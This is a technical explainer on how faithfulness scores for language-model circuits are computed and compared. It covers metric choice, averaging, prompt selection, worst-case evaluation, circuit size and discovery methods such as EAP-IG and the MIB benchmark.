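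- *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* measures the distance from 1 in either direction. By this measure, the garden-path circuits' errors are 0.80 and 2.48, so the one with the higher score is the worse match.

Capping can also change an average. Two circuits that score 60 and 140 per cent average 100 without a cap and 80 with one.

### What each metric ignores

Even with the same end points, the percentage depends on the metric. Suppose a model can answer only "Mary" or "John" and the right answer is "Mary". The logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0 for the empty circuit and 2.5 for the discovered circuit, so the discovered circuit scores 71 per cent. If the metric is instead the probability of "Mary", the values are 0.97, 0.50 and 0.92, and the same circuit scores 90 per cent.

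| Metric | Full model | Empty circuit | Circuit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 3.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 71% |
| Probability of "Mary" | 97.1% | 50% | 92.4% | 90% |
| Log-probability of "Mary" | −0.030 | −0.693 | −0.079 | 93% |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0 | 0.561 | 0.020 | 96% |
| Accuracy | Right | Right half the time | Right | 100% |

The logit difference gives the lowest score because the other metrics in the table saturate, while it keeps rising steadily as the model becomes more certain. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so a component can easily add 1 to the logit difference regardless of what the others contribute. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda consider it a natural unit for transformers, and they trust it most when metrics disagree.

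The logit difference compares only two answers. When more than two are plausible, a circuit can give the right answer a higher logit than the chosen wrong one but give a third answer a higher logit still. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by comparing the right answer with whichever other candidate the model ranks highest.

Probability saturates near 0 and 1. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In their example, they patch successive layers of GPT-2 medium as it completes "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference produced a jump in the probability of the right answer. The probability levelled off after layer 18. Log-probability also levels off once the right answer becomes the model's top choice. Neither metric can distinguish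 a component that favours "Mary" from one that favours names in general.

Probability can also hide inhibitory components. If a corrupted prompt has already reduced the right answer's probability to nearly zero, a component that lowers it further has almost no visible effect. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the metric affects which parts of a prompt seem important. They patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL while it recalled facts and calculated a ratio measuring the relative importance of the subject's last token. When they corrupted the prompt by swapping tokens, the ratio was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the logit difference. When they added noise instead, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77.

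Researchers often use probability for tasks with many valid answers, because they can add up the answers' probabilities. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* uses probability for verb agreement and the greater-than task, and logit difference for IOI. But the sum still misses any answer that the researcher leaves off the list. Hanna and Mueller originally included a third type of garden-path sentence, such as "The woman brought the mail", and compared the probabilities of a full stop and "was". On the version meant to allow only the less expected reading, the model put most of its probability on "to", which doesn't distinguish between the two readings. They dropped this sentence type from the rest of the study.

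Accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, so it isn't affected by any change that leaves the top answer the same. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against using it to search for components, because a model's performance usually depends on many contributions and a search based on accuracy may find only the one that moves the right answer into first place. They consider accuracy more suitable for testing a finished circuit, because researchers often care about whether the model gets the answer right.

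Researchers can compare a circuit's answers with the correct ones or with the model's. Suppose the model gets 90 of 100 two-choice prompts right, and the circuit gets the same 90 right plus 5 more. Dividing the circuit's accuracy by the model's gives 106 per cent, but the circuit agrees with the model on only 95 per cent of the prompts. Zhang and colleagues measure agreement, which suits their question of whether circuits explain a model's errors.

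KL divergence compares the probabilities of every possible next word and is zero only when the circuit matches the full model exactly. To express it as a percentage, one can divide the circuit's divergence by the empty circuit's and subtract the result from 1. The score can never exceed 100 per cent, because any departure from the full model makes KL positive. This includes departures caused by omitting inhibitory parts, which is partly why *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* proposed KL.

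The drawback is that KL also counts differences unrelated to the task. In the IOI task, for example, it penalises a circuit for changing the probabilities of words other than the two names. KL can also fail numerically. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that some probabilities in Pythia-160M were so small that the computer rounded them to zero, which made the divergence infinite. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses the raw divergence as its measure of faithfulness and reports accuracy and the right answer's probability separately.

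Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several metrics, since this takes little extra computation once the model has run. They expect all the metrics to lead to the same conclusion about whether a finished circuit works. In the Mary and John example, all of them show that the circuit works, but the percentages range from 71 to 100, so readers learn little from a percentage unless they know which metric it uses.

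### Averaging before or after dividing

Averaging each prompt's percentage can give a very different score from dividing the average logit differences, as with these two invented prompts and an empty circuit at 0:

| | Full model | Circuit | Circuit's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 90% |
| Prompt 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 500% |
| Average | 3.05 | 2.95 | |

The ratio of the averages is 97 per cent (2.95/3.05), but the average of the ratios is 295 per cent. Prompt 2 causes almost all of this difference, although the circuit is closer to the full model on prompt 2 (0.4 away) than on prompt 1 (0.6 away).

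The ratio of averages is a weighted average of the individual scores. Each prompt's weight is its share of the full model's total, so prompt 1 gets 98 per cent of the weight and prompt 2 gets 2 per cent. The average of ratios weights the prompts equally. It is higher than the ratio of averages whenever the circuit's percentages tend to be higher on prompts where the full model has a weaker preference.

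Miller and colleagues got a substantially higher score for the IOI circuit when they divided before averaging, and they found that a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01, for example, a circuit with a difference of 2 scores 20,000 per cent.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* both average the metric over examples before dividing. *Same Task, Different Circuits* computes a ratio for each example and then averages the ratios. Hanna and Mueller do the same, even though they cite *Sparse Feature Circuits* for their definition. Averaging ratios may have contributed to their score of 3.48. They had only 24 sentences of each type, and if 23 of them scored exactly 1 and the other scored 61, the average would be 3.5. The score moved gradually towards 1 as they added features, but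 that doesn't rule out this explanation, because extreme ratios also shrink as a circuit approaches the full model.

Researchers disagree about how much the variation between prompts matters. Miller and colleagues find it concerning because the IOI circuit's scores spread over as much as 50 percentage points even in the middle half of the prompts. They conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

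*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* describes the variation in faithfulness scores as largely harmless. For one verb-agreement sentence in GPT-2 small, the score was 0.267 away from a perfect 1 with a 31-edge circuit and about 80 away with a larger circuit. Such extreme values mostly occurred on sentences where the full model's preference barely changed between the clean and corrupted prompts. The score is calculated by dividing by this change. Before that division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger on sentences where the model's preference changed a lot.

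According to the paper, a circuit of fixed size tends to cover a smaller share of the model's behaviour on the weaker sentences because the model's most important edges contribute much less there, while the minor ones contribute only slightly less. The paper recommends that an overall score penalise low coverage less on prompts with small effects, as the ratio of averages already does.

Division by a number close to zero accounts well for the extreme scores but less well for the spread Miller and colleagues found in the middle half of the prompts. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on the IOI task is 3.56, so the denominator is probably not close to zero for most of those prompts.

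The ratio of averages can still hide errors that cancel. In the two-prompt example, the average shortfall is 0.1. Averaging the sizes of the errors instead, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did, gives 0.5 and a score of 1 − 0.5/3.05, or 84 per cent. A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* noted that opposing effects could still cancel within a single example but thought this less likely in practice.

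## Choosing the prompts

A faithfulness score describes how a circuit performs on one set of prompts, and the same circuit can score very differently on another. Researchers choose which prompts to test, which altered prompts supply the replacement activations, and how many of each to use. Wang and colleagues' figure of 87 per cent for their 26 heads, for instance, applies to sentences from their 15 templates, not to identifying indirect objects in general.

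### Variation within one task

IOI sentences name the answer either first, as in "Mary and John" followed by "John" (ABBA), or second, as in "John and Mary" followed by "John" (BABA). Miller and colleagues found that Wang and colleagues' circuit scores systematically higher on BABA prompts, but don't explain why.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* shows a similar gap for a circuit that an algorithm found in GPT-2 small from prompts in both orders. The circuit scored 0.76 on BABA prompts and 0.40 on ABBA prompts, so a researcher could nearly double the reported score by testing only BABA prompts instead of only ABBA prompts. The task itself doesn't seem to cause the gap, since the corresponding circuit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.87 and 0.88, and the one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher on ABBA prompts (1.09) than on BABA prompts (0.93).

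Scores on single prompts vary much more. In Miller and colleagues' tests, they ranged from below zero to tens of thousands of per cent. Scores below zero usually occur when the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, and the very high scores result from dividing by a tiny logit difference. The probability that the docstring circuit assigned to the right answer also varied widely between prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that an ideal circuit's scores should vary little across a task. If they vary a lot, the choice of components may partly reflect a balance between very high scores on some prompts and very low scores on others.

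The IOI circuit's score rises with the size of the reference set, probably because an average over about seven sentences per template still contains traces of the particular names in those sentences. The number of test prompts affects how much a score varies by chance. To estimate this variation, the data-driven study resampled each set of 200 test prompts twice, scored the same circuit on both samples, and repeated this 2,000 times. For each set, it recorded the 95th percentile of the difference between the two scores. The median of these values was 5.6 percentage points, and they ranged from 1.3 for arithmetic in Llama to 21.9 for one of Qwen's tasks. A three-point difference between two circuits tested on separate sets of 200 prompts could therefore easily be due to chance.

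### Looking for the worst cases

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested the IOI, docstring and greater-than circuits for failures that an average can hide. For each task, they combined 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 altered ones into a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit on the clean prompt and replaced the values of the edges outside the circuit with those from the altered prompt. They measured the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's, and examined the pairs with the largest divergence.

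If the model is certain of an answer and the circuit gives that answer a probability of 1 in 10, the KL divergence is 2.3. At 1 in 1,000 it is 6.9.

In the main experiment, any clean prompt could be paired with any altered prompt from the same task. A second experiment used the stricter pairing from earlier work, in which the two prompts differ only in the details that matter for the task. In IOI, for example, both prompts have the same place and object.

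| Circuit | Pairing | Average | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-than | Matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

Even with matched pairs, the IOI circuit's largest divergence was 15 times its average. The prompts with the largest divergences are ordinary. In one, Brandon and Rachel have fun at a store and Rachel gives a basketball to someone. The model predicts "Brandon", but the circuit predicts "Rachel", with a logit about 6 higher than its second choice. The paper lists ten of the worst matched pairs for IOI, and in all ten the model predicts the right person while the circuit predicts the giver.

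The docstring circuit also failed on ordinary inputs. With matched pairs, it usually predicted an argument that the documentation had already described. With free pairs, seven of the ten worst cases used the same altered prompt, a function with an argument called "file". In all seven, the circuit copied "file" from the altered prompt as its output.

The greater-than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst free pairs, its top answer matched the model's. In most of these pairs, the original sentence had a start year very late in the century, such as 1694, which leaves only a few valid endings. The altered sentence had a start year ending in 01, which allows almost any ending. A large divergence is predictable in that case.

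The two researchers noticed that many of the worst IOI prompts involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that romantic objects may activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The evidence is thin, because their prompts use only eight objects and a basketball appears in four of the ten worst free pairs.

They defend free pairing by arguing that the place and the object play no part in Wang and colleagues' explanation, so changing them shouldn't matter. Free pairing is a fair test of the claim that the circuit ignores both, but it also gives the model conflicting information about the rest of the sentence, which is a different problem from choosing the wrong name. In eight of the ten worst free pairs, the circuit's top answer was "them". That fits the altered sentence, in which a third person gives something to the other two.

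The circuit gave the right name in the remaining two pairs. The logits listed for those pairs imply a far smaller divergence at the final word than the 13 or more that the paper reports, so the matched results are a more reliable guide to how badly the circuit can get the answer wrong.

#### How many prompts a worst case needs

A researcher can use the worst result in a random sample of prompts to limit how often other prompts give worse results, but not to find how bad the worst possible prompt is. Suppose the researcher draws 59 prompts at random. The chance that all 59 come from the best 95 per cent of prompts is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. The researcher can therefore be 95 per cent confident that no more than one prompt in 20 is worse than the worst of the 59. Lowering that limit to one prompt in 100, with the same confidence, takes 299 prompts.

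A bound based on the single worst result can be far too pessimistic. uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a general formula that lets researchers use a less extreme result from a larger sample:

**chance that the bound holds = chance that fewer than k of the n results fall below the true percentile**

Here n is the sample size, and the bound is the kth smallest result. For example, with 1,049 samples, the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile with 95 per cent probability. The samples have to be independent, but the million pairs in the main experiment reuse the same 2,000 prompts, so the paper treats them as only 1,000 samples when calculating the bound.

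### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

New prompts can also show whether researchers have described a circuit's algorithm correctly. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tests the IOI circuit on sentences that its published algorithm shouldn't be able to solve. The DoubleIO prompts add a statement such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. Both names then appear twice, so an algorithm that discards every repeated name has none left. TripleIO prompts mention Mary a third time. GPT-2 small still prefers "Mary" on both kinds of prompt, though less strongly than on the original prompts.

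| Prompts | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The score rises to 259 per cent because the model's preference weakens and the circuit's doesn't. Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the ablation. In an ordinary IOI sentence, only John's name appears twice, so the circuit's definition lets the duplicate-token heads receive information only from the second "John". DoubleIO prompts are harder because Mary's name is repeated too, but the test replaces the information from the second "Mary" with an average. The circuit therefore detects only the repetition of John's name and correctly answers "Mary".

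The heads' attention supports this account. One S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as strongly to "John" in the circuit.

When the team searched for circuits for the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads. For DoubleIO they added 10 edges to the original 110, and for TripleIO they added 20. The new edges carry information from the extra mentions of Mary. They made the circuits worse at the task and therefore closer to the model, with scores of 0.77 and 0.79.

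Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well. This is reasonable for the heads, but the three-step algorithm doesn't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. They found that part of the explanation is a previous-token head that attends mainly to whichever name came first. On DoubleIO prompts, the model's logit difference was 2.83 when Mary came first and 1.20 when John did.

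### Transfer from one variant to another

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tested transfer on a larger scale, with GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its four tasks were IOI, addition, continuing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and must name the contents of one box. The researchers wrote 32 variants of these tasks, which differed in wording, difficulty or the kind of names used. For each variant that a model could handle, they searched for a circuit containing 5 per cent of the model's edges and scored it on 200 test prompts from each comparable variant.

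The table gives some of the results for IOI in GPT-2 small. The columns are the test prompts. "Letters" means names such as "Person X", and "extra sentence" means a sentence inserted before the final one.

| Circuit found on | Two names | Extra sentence | Letters | Passive | Three names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Letters | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
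| Three names | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the first row, the two-name circuit's score falls 31 points, from 0.73 to 0.42, when the sentence has three names. Only 14 of those points come from using the two-name circuit instead of the one found on three-name prompts, which scores 0.56 on them. GPT-2 small also gets only 61 per cent of the three-name prompts right, so part of the drop may be because the variant is hard for the model, rather than because the model solves it in a different way.

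The study compares each circuit with the one found on the variant being tested. It counts a transfer as failed if the shortfall exceeds the chance variation estimated by resampling. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

If a circuit found on one prompt variant works on another but not the reverse, that is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because one variant may need more of the same components. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from ESM-3, a model trained on proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and some contain two copies of a segment, either identical or with small differences. The researchers hid one amino acid, which the model could recover from the other copy. The circuit for inexact copies also worked on exact copies, but the circuits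 for exact copies didn't fully recover the model's performance on inexact ones. The circuit for inexact copies was slightly larger and contained most of the components of the others.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of different mechanisms. Four are IOI pairs, including the change from names to letters in all three models. The other three are entity-binding pairs involving questions about the last of eight boxes. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the third box scored 0.39 on questions about the eighth, where the eighth box's own circuit scored 0.93. In the other direction, the scores were 0.96 and 1.08. No arithmetic pair failed this way. Llama's circuit for sums written in symbols scored 0.93 on those sums and 1.00 on sums written in words.

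Some of the failures are marginal. One Qwen pair fell short by 5.9 points in one direction, when 5.3 points were allowed for chance. That allowance covers the choice of test prompts but not the choice of prompts used to find the circuit, which also affects the result. Circuits found on two separate halves of the same variant overlapped by only 0.58, measured as the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was between 0.30 and 0.48 for the seven pairs that failed in both directions, and would be about 0.03 for random circuits.

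A failed transfer can also mean that the search missed a good circuit. In the table, the circuit found on letters scored 0.67 on three-name prompts, 11 points higher than the circuit found on the three-name prompts themselves. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which the search found no faithful circuit for one IOI prompt, but searches on paraphrases of that prompt produced some circuits that worked on the original. Choosing the best of several circuits makes a high score easier to reach, so the researcher has to test the chosen circuit on new prompts.

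Many scores in the data-driven study's tables are also near or below zero. Most come from EAP, an older search method that estimates each edge's importance more crudely. The lowest, −0.85, is for an EAP circuit that the researchers both found and tested on three-name prompts. A circuit that fails on its own data can't show anything about transfer, and the researchers warn against reading these scores as evidence about mechanisms. The highest score, 2.49, comes from entity-binding prompts on which Qwen does barely better than the empty circuit, so the researchers leave those prompts out of their comparison.

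#### When one set of prompts contains two tasks

A high score on a varied set of prompts doesn't show that the model handles them all the same way. The data-driven study mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks, addition and entity binding, and searched for a single circuit. In Llama, the circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. But the circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

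Nearly all the mixed circuit's edges came from the two separate circuits. About 28 per cent belonged to both, 15 per cent only to the addition circuit and 55 per cent only to the entity-binding circuit. With EAP, two of the nine mixtures didn't produce a circuit that worked well on both tasks. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit's score couldn't tell that the circuit combined two tasks.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds that rephrasing the prompts for what people regard as one task changes which circuit a search returns, and that this variation is hard to reduce. The paper suggests that no circuit covers every version of a task. It proposes defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, but notes that there is no principled way to tell which prompt templates use the same circuit. The definition also makes claims about a circuit harder to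 disprove, since a researcher can say that any prompt the circuit can't handle belongs to a different task.

### The altered prompts

An altered prompt should remove the information the model needs for the task and leave the rest alone. In the IOI results, the average divergence rose from 0.59 to 5.15 when the altered sentences could also have a different place and object.

Pomerants and colleagues found a much smaller effect in the protein model. To find a circuit for repeated segments, they changed the copy from which the model could read the hidden amino acid. They compared circuits found with four kinds of change:

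- replacing every amino acid in that copy with its closest biochemical match
- replacing half of them with very dissimilar ones
- shuffling their order
- hiding all of them

Before searching, they checked that these changes disrupted the model's predictions much more than the same changes to an unrelated part of the protein. Changing only 20 per cent of the copy had a weaker effect, so they didn't use that version to find circuits.

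The choice of altered sequence affected the size of a circuit more than the mechanism it pointed to. Replacing each amino acid with its closest match gave the smallest circuits that reached a score of 85 per cent, and most of their components also appeared in the larger ones. Circuits found with one kind of change kept similar scores when the researchers tested them with another. When the researchers shuffled the copy instead, they also found 83 per cent of the neurons that mattered with the closest-match replacements.

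This doesn't contradict the IOI result. All four changes disrupt the same source of information, whereas free pairing in IOI also changes details unrelated to choosing a name. The protein circuits also include most of the model's MLP layers, so, like the larger circuits in *Circuit Condensation*, they probably depend less on replacement values.

Pomerants and colleagues also repeated their search on five different samples of proteins. Of the 180 attention heads that appeared in at least one of the circuits for inexact copies, 149 appeared in four or more. Only 3,394 of 9,461 neurons did. Claims about particular neurons therefore require repeating the search on more samples than claims about heads do.

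### Testing and reporting across prompts

A researcher can set aside several prompt variants before searching for a circuit, then score the finished circuit on them. Each variant should change only one thing, such as the word order or the kind of names, so that the cause of a failure can be identified. The score is easier to interpret when compared with the full model's accuracy on the same variant and with the score of a circuit found on that variant. Repeating the test with a second kind of altered prompt shows whether the result depends on the kind used first.

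The spread within each variant is as informative as its average. Single-prompt percentages can be misleading when the model has only a weak preference, so the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the model's is a better figure to report. The range covering the middle half of the prompts shows the gap's usual size, and the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers shows how often the gap matters. Separate figures for each template and name order can reveal patterns like the IOI circuit's weakness on ABBA prompts.

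A high percentile of the error is a more stable measure of the worst case than the single largest error, but the report should state how many prompts it was computed from. Listing the worst prompts lets readers look for a common cause. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that search algorithms could use such failures to find more robust circuits. Anyone who does this needs new prompts for the final test, because the circuit will have been fitted to the old ones.

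## Choosing the circuit's size and comparing discovery methods

The full model, treated as a circuit, always scores 100 per cent, and researchers can usually raise a circuit's score by adding more of the model to it. A score of 85 per cent is strong for a circuit with 1 per cent of the model's edges but weak for one with 60 per cent. Readers therefore need both the score and the size, whether a study fixes the score and reports the size, as Gao and colleagues did with weight-sparse transformers, or fixes the size and reports the score.

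### Counting the parts

A circuit's apparent size depends on the unit counted. The IOI circuit contains 18 per cent of the model's attention heads but 1.1 per cent of its head-position pairs.

Percentages of edges don't compare well across models either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits for the same task kept 29 to 32 per cent of the edges in Pythia-70m but only 2.5 to 3.2 per cent in Pythia-1.4b, which has 20 times as many parameters. The number of possible edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so a circuit with a given number of edges is a much smaller share of a larger model's edges. The circuits in Pythia-1.4b also matched the full model less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.51 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.27 for Pythia-70m, so their smaller percentages may come partly from a looser fit.

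To compare circuits made of different units, Mueller and colleagues measure every circuit's size in edges. Keeping a node counts as keeping all its outgoing edges, and keeping part of a node's output counts as keeping the same fraction of each edge. Suppose an MLP layer has 200 outgoing edges and its output is a list of 768 numbers. A circuit that keeps 192 of those numbers has kept a quarter of the output, which counts as 50 edges. This puts every circuit on one scale, but it makes circuits of nodes look large, because a single node can count as hundreds of edges.

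### From a ranking to a circuit

Most circuit discovery methods score every edge or node by importance. The researcher then keeps as many of the top-scoring ones as they like, so one ranking yields a circuit of any size. *CircuitKIT* alone includes thirteen such methods.

The most direct way to score an edge is to replace its activation with the value from a corrupted prompt, run the model and record how much the metric changes. In GPT-2 small, this takes more than 32,000 runs for each pair of prompts. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the changes at once from two forward runs and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to find how the loss responds to each part of a model. For an edge from node u to node v, the estimate is:

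**change in loss ≈ (u's output on the corrupted prompt − u's output on the clean prompt) · (gradient of the loss at v's input)**

The loss is the negated task metric. The gradient measures how steeply the loss changes as v's input changes, and EAP assumes this slope is constant from the clean value to the corrupted one.

That assumption fails when the slope happens to be zero at the clean value. Suppose the metric rises by 3 for each unit of signal along an edge until the signal reaches 1, and then stays level. The signal is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, so corrupting the edge lowers the metric by 3. But the slope at 2 is zero, so EAP's estimate of the edge's effect is also zero.

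Hanna and colleagues fixed this by adapting integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which input tokens matter. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors of the two prompts in several proportions and averages the gradients computed at each blend. With five blends and a signal that changes linearly with the blend, the slopes in the example are 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0 at signals of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Multiplying the average slope of 1.2 by the change of 2 gives an estimated effect of 2.4, close to the true effect of 3.

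Building a circuit from the top-scoring edges can leave some of them connected to nothing, so Hanna and colleagues start from the output and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into the circuit built so far. They rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, which brings in edges that hinder the task. Ranking by signed score would give a circuit that performs better but leaves those edges out.

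They tried circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges on six tasks in GPT-2 small. For verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 edges. At 100 and 200 edges, nothing remained after they removed nodes with no path from the input or to the output. The other methods all gave a high score to the edge from the input to the first MLP layer, which this task requires. EAP-IG did at least as well as EAP on every task, but it didn't always do well. On IOI, with the logit difference as the metric, both levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching soon passed 0.8.

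### Why agreement with earlier circuits isn't enough

Researchers had previously judged discovery methods by overlap, meaning how many parts of a hand-found circuit a method recovers. EAP did well on overlap but still produced circuits that failed at the task. This can happen when a circuit contains nearly all the right nodes but lacks the one edge that the rest depend on.

Hanna and colleagues also tested circuit overlap as a measure of whether two tasks use the same mechanism. In one task, GPT-2 small completes "diamonds, and other" with a category such as "gems". In another, it completes "Tirana, the capital of" with the country. The two circuits share 58 per cent of the nodes that appear in either. The category circuit scored 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on the category task. No symmetric measure of overlap can predict both results. The category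 circuit is also much larger, which probably helps it on other tasks, so this comparison partly reflects size.

Across all of Hanna and colleagues' pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86, but most of the agreement comes from pairs that share almost nothing or almost everything. Overlap was a poor guide to faithfulness for the pairs in between, and they recommend measuring faithfulness directly. They say overlap could help show whether a circuit is missing parts that hinder the task if the hand-found circuit is a trustworthy reference, but they doubt that it is.

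### Why a single threshold can mislead

Hanna and colleagues wanted circuits that reached their 85 per cent threshold with only 1 or 2 per cent of the edges. The threshold is still common. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses EAP-IG on four models and takes the smallest circuit that reaches 85 per cent.

The threshold can determine which of two models seems to have the simpler circuit. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares IOI circuits in an ordinary model and one with adversarial training, which exposes a model to inputs designed to make it fail. Between about 64 and 512 edges, the ordinary model's circuit scored higher. Both circuits reached 85 per cent at the same number of edges on the grid of sizes tested, so a comparison at that threshold alone would show a tie. After that, the adversarially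 trained model's curve kept climbing steeply, while the ordinary model's curve flattened and it needed a much larger circuit to get close to 100 per cent.

### Two ways to summarise the whole curve

Mueller and colleagues designed their benchmark, MIB, to avoid picking a threshold. It scores a method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges, and joins the scores with straight lines. Two areas summarise the resulting curve:

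- **CPR** (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better.
- **CMD** (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and a horizontal line at 1, whether the curve is above or below the line. Zero is best.

Here are two invented methods, scored at five sizes.

| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
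| Method A | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.25 |
| Method B | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The area under each stretch of the curve is its width times its average height. Method A's CPR is therefore 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.07. CMD uses the average distance from 1 instead of the average height. For method A, these distances are 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, so its CMD is 0.07 + 0.02 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.25.

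Method A has the better CPR and method B the better CMD. Both curves fall below 1 by the same total area, 0.09, so the rankings differ only because A's curve also rises above 1, by an area of 0.16. That area improves A's CPR and worsens its CMD. If a curve never rises above 1, its CMD is 1 minus its CPR, so the two metrics can rank methods differently only when at least one method finds circuits that outperform the full model.

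Both areas give every percentage point of size the same weight. *Slaying the Hydra* objects that the step from 1 to 2 per cent of the edges then counts no more than the step from 50 to 51, and proposes a summary that gives more credit to curves that rise early. Equal weighting can hide large differences between small circuits. Suppose one method's circuits score 0.9 at every size up to 2 per cent and another's score 0.1, and the two are equal from 5 per cent onwards. Their CPRs differ by less than 0.03, although only the first method has found a small circuit that works. Anyone using these summaries should also show the curve, with sizes on a logarithmic scale.

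The equal weighting also explains why random circuits get a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. Even if a method recovers nothing until it has more than half the edges, the straight line from 0 at 50 per cent to 1 at 100 per cent has an area of 0.25 under it.

### What the benchmark found

MIB covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks are IOI, addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions from the ARC benchmark. Mueller and colleagues report results for eleven combinations of model and task, leaving out those where the model does poorly. The ablated edges take their values from a matched prompt, usually one with a different answer.

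EAP-IG did best overall on both metrics. Its CMD was 0.04 or less on IOI in all four models, but 0.22 on the harder science questions in Llama. Its CPR on IOI reached 3.20 in Gemma, so its circuits scored 320 per cent on average across the range of sizes.

Those two sets of results describe different circuits. Mueller and colleagues keep the edges with the highest signed scores to measure CPR, and the edges with the largest absolute scores to measure CMD. A method that does well on both has therefore not found one set of circuits that is good in both ways.

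In 2025, the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, ran a competition on the benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new methods from three teams. One team combined existing methods, and its best entry averaged the edge scores from four of them. Another recomputed EAP-IG's scores on many resamples of the training prompts and discarded edges whose score kept changing sign. It also fixed the share of helpful edges in each circuit. The third scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

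The table gives results for IOI on the benchmark's private test set, which has names and objects that don't appear in the training data.

| Method | GPT-2 small: CPR | GPT-2 small: CMD | Qwen: CPR | Qwen: CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 2.39 | 0.01 | 1.20 | 0.48 |
| EAP | 1.26 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG | 1.89 | 0.03 | 1.73 | 0.02 |
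| Integrated gradients on nodes | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Average of four methods (2025) | 2.43 | 0.03 | 1.88 | 0.02 |
| Stable edges only (2025) | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.71 | 0.01 |
| Path scoring (2025) | 2.24 | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

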